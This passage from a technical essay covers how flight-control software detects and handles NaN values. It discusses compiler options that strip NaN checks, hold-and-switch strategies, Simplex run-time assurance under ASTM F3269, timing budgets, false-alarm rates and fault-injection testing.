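Compiler developers disagree about whether this is reasonable. Some argue that a programmer who chooses the option has promised that no NaN will occur, so a test for one is dead code. Schaeffer (2014), in *isnan fails with -ffast-math*, argued the opposite from experience with a fluid-dynamics program. The program was never supposed to produce a NaN, and the test was there to stop it if something went wrong. A safety check has the same purpose, so the flight program should not use these options.

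With the same build file, one version of Clang can remove NaN tests and the next can keep them. LLVM's *Make ffp-model=fast honor non-finite-values, introduce ffp-model=aggressive* describes a change that made the "fast" setting respect NaN and infinity and moved its old behaviour to a new setting, "aggressive".

A test on the raw bits usually survives these options because it uses only integers:

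```c
uint32_t bits;
memcpy(&bits, &x, sizeof bits);
if ((bits & 0x7F800000u) == 0x7F800000u) fault = 1;   /* infinity or NaN */
```

The developers still have to confirm that the checks are in the program that will fly. GCC and Clang both define a symbol, \_\_FINITE_MATH_ONLY\_\_, that is 1 when the dangerous option is on, so three lines in each source file can stop the build:

```c
#if __FINITE_MATH_ONLY__
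#error "NaN checks may not survive"
#endif
```

They can then read the machine code for each check and look for the comparison and the branch. In the thread that jmltt started, a ModalAI engineer did this for the drone's limiter using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which identified the minimum instruction that caused the fault.

Finally, testers should send NaNs to the finished program on the flight computer, through the same message buffer that the sensor uses. If the test code uses a constant NaN instead, the compiler may evaluate the check at compile time, and the check would then not run during the test. At 100,000 tests per second, sending all 16.8 million binary32 NaNs takes less than three minutes.

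### Halting, holding or switching

A program can set the processor to trap the first invalid operation. On Linux, the trap normally ends the program. Halting stops the NaN from spreading, but it leaves the actuators without new commands. A backup can also halt for the same reason. Ariane 501 was lost after the same software error shut down both its main and backup inertial reference units. Halting makes sense where a separate, healthy computer takes over at once, or on a satellite that can tumble safely. Some spacecraft also restart automatically. In NOS3's *Scenario*, an exercise with NASA's open-source flight software, students define a limit on a telemetry value and a stored sequence of commands that resets the spacecraft when the value crosses that limit.

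Holding the last good command is the gentlest response to a single bad reading. The program has to keep the NaN out of the integral as well, and it has to count how long it has been holding:

```c
if (ok(pitch, -90.0f, 90.0f)) {
    u = controller(pitch);        /* updates the integral */
    held = 0;
} else {
    u = last_good;                /* leaves it alone      */
    if (++held > 3) use_backup();
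}
```

In the ten-cycle trace of the toy aircraft, the pitch sensor returned NaN once, and on x86 the pitch ended more than 17 degrees from where it should have been. With this code, the pitch stays within 0.13 degrees of its value in the fault-free flight.

The end of a hold needs as much care as the start. On the Qantas A330, the flight control computers held the previous value for 1.2 seconds after a spike in the angle-of-attack reading. According to the investigation report that Albright quotes, they then accepted the next reading as valid, so a second spike at that moment got through. In the code above, one good reading resets the counter, so a sensor that kept repeating three NaNs and one good reading would never trigger the backup. Requiring several good readings in a row before the reset prevents this.

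Switching to a backup controller is the right response to a lasting fault, provided the NaN does not reach the backup. The backup should keep its own integral and state estimate, and update them from checked readings while the main controller is still flying. An estimator that starts after the fault may need time to find the aircraft's attitude. To avoid a jolt, the backup can set its integral so that its first command equals the last good one. If the last good command was 7 degrees and the backup's other terms add up to 5, the integral starts at 2.

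*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also allows control to return to the main controller once the vehicle is safe and stable. The program must first reset the main controller's integral and filters, or they will still contain the NaN when that controller takes over.

### The time budget

How long the program can hold a command depends on the vehicle. Some aircraft are unstable without constant correction. If any deviation from the intended attitude doubles every 0.25 seconds while the command stays fixed, then after t seconds it is 2^(t/0.25) times as large. At 80 Hz, each cycle of the control loop lasts 12.5 milliseconds.

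| Hold | Time | Growth of the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 0.0125 s | 4% |
| 3 cycles | 0.0375 s | 11% |
| 8 cycles | 0.1 s | 32% |
| 20 cycles | 0.25 s | doubles |
| 80 cycles | 1 s | 16 times |

Holding a command for three cycles is therefore almost harmless, but holding it for a second is not, and neither is a one-second computer restart. If the backup can recover from 8 degrees, an aircraft that is 1 degree off when the fault begins can double its error three times, which takes 0.75 seconds. If it is 4 degrees off, it has 0.25 seconds. Detection, switching and the actuator's delay must fit into that time, and ASTM requires designers to quantify the whole sequence, from sensor input to the end of the recovery. A command held from the middle of a sharp manoeuvre would leave less time, because it keeps pushing the aircraft.

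### Run-time assurance

The arrangement of a main controller, a monitor and a backup is called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to the problem of trying out new controllers on dangerous machines.

ASTM's F3269 sets requirements for this idea in aircraft and calls it run-time assurance. It adds a component that checks all data before the monitor or the backup may use them. It also separates the outer boundary of safe flight from the inner threshold at which the monitor switches. Suppose safe flight ends at 8 degrees for the unstable aircraft. If the switch takes 0.1 seconds, the threshold can be no higher than about 6 degrees, because 6 degrees grows to 8 in that time. If the switch takes 0.5 seconds, the threshold drops to 2 degrees, where ordinary gusts may trigger it.

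According to ASTM, the system protects the vehicle only in states where the monitor can detect the problem and a backup can recover the vehicle. If the only pitch sensor returns NaN, a good monitor detects it at once, but a backup that needs the same sensor cannot recover the vehicle.

In the best-established example, the main controller is a human pilot. An automatic system on US Air Force F-16s detects an imminent crash into the ground, takes control, flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back. There is much less experience with learned controllers. The F-15 and Astrobee flights both used monitors, but neither case involved a NaN.

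*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats run-time assurance as a complement to proof where nobody can verify the complete system. The proofs supply limits, and the monitor enforces them. Other researchers want to avoid unnecessary switches between the neural controller and its backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design in which the backup sends limited information to the neural controller, and proposes closer cooperation between learned and safety-checked perception. If data also flow from the learned components to the safety-checked ones, they need a NaN check on the way.

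### Identical channels and assurance credit

Two computers that run the same program on the same readings produce the same NaN. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital control in nuclear plants, where software faults shared by every identical copy are the main common-cause concern and design diversity is the established defence. *Glass Box at Orbit* similarly notes that three computers that load the same corrupted weights file will give the same wrong answer, and a majority vote will accept it. The backup therefore needs different code from the main controller, its own compiled copy of small shared functions such as a limiter, and preferably its own sensors.

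The credit given to the monitor depends on this independence, and a monitor that lets NaNs through gets none for protecting against them. Suppose a network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and backup fail to handle one in 1,000 of those commands. A catastrophe then occurs once in a million hours. To reduce that to once in a billion hours, they could miss only one dangerous command in a million. Showing that by random tests, with 95% confidence, would take about three million dangerous commands without a miss.

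F3269 sets no fixed credit and leaves the assurance level of the monitor and backup to the safety assessment. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to conventional assurance of the network. An FAA engineer co-wrote the paper in which Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the standard, which shows official interest but not acceptance. According to the standard, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions when its committee wrote it.

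### False alarms and faults in the monitor

Every monitor can also disconnect a healthy controller. If this happens once in 10,000 flight hours, and one in 10,000 switches to the backup ends in a crash, the monitor causes an average of one crash per 100 million flight hours. That is ten times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure condition. Critics of elaborate monitors therefore have a reasonable objection, especially where the backup flies badly or a switch occurs just before landing.

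A plain NaN check hardly ever raises a false alarm, because no working sensor should deliver a NaN. The exception is in programs such as PX4 that use NaN deliberately as a marker. Checks with a statistical threshold raise more false alarms. If sensor noise follows a normal distribution, a test that rejects readings more than three standard deviations from the prediction rejects 0.27% of good ones, or about 780 an hour at 80 Hz. Switching only after three rejections in a row would reduce this to one false switch in about 175 hours, if the errors were independent, but would add three cycles of delay.

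ASTM recommends specifying an acceptable false alarm rate and preventing rapid switching between controllers. It requires designers to detect and handle failures of the monitor itself, and warns them not to use run-time assurance to excuse a poor main controller. A sensible design uses the NaN and range checks everywhere and adds more complicated monitors only where they prevent more crashes than they cause.

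### Fault-injection tests

A check that never fires in normal flight could be broken for years without anyone noticing. Engineers can test the check with fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt a value and watch what the whole system does.

| Where | What to inject |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings | NaN, both infinities, the largest finite number, and wrong but plausible values |
| Integrators, filters and previous command | The same values |
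| Weights | Single-bit flips that last until the program reloads the weights |
| Hidden-layer values | Bit flips that last for one cycle |
| Final command | NaN just before the conversion to an integer |
| Monitor and backup | NaN in their inputs, limits and stored values |

*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* makes the same distinction between weights and hidden values. It kept each set of faulty weights for 1,000 images but chose new faults in the hidden values for every image. To save time, it flipped only the sign and exponent bits, where flips do the most damage. A small controller can be tested with every single-bit flip in its weights. InnoCube's microcontroller runs its network in 38 milliseconds, so this test would take less than four hours for one input.

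Testers should vary how long each fault lasts and when it occurs, and inject it into each computer in turn and then into all of them together. They also need the vehicle in the loop, because a flipped bit that changes a command slightly may not affect the flight, but one that the software detects too late may end it. *MAVFI* (2021) corrupts values throughout a simulated drone's software, from perception to control, and measures the effect on flight time and the share of successful missions.

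*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* suggests two questions for such tests: whether the system detects the corruption before it reaches an actuator, and whether a restart restores coherent control. For a NaN, the run passes if all of these hold:

- every command that reaches the actuator is finite, within its limits and not an accidental hard-over
- the program reports the fault and responds within the time budget
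- the vehicle stays inside its safe boundary throughout
- every stored value is finite again after the recovery

The test program has to check these conditions with comparisons that a NaN fails. Testers should also run the same flights without a fault, to count false alarms, and repeat some of the flights with a fault after removing a check. If removing the check changes nothing, either the fault never reached that check or another check caught the fault first, so the test has not yet shown that the removed check works.
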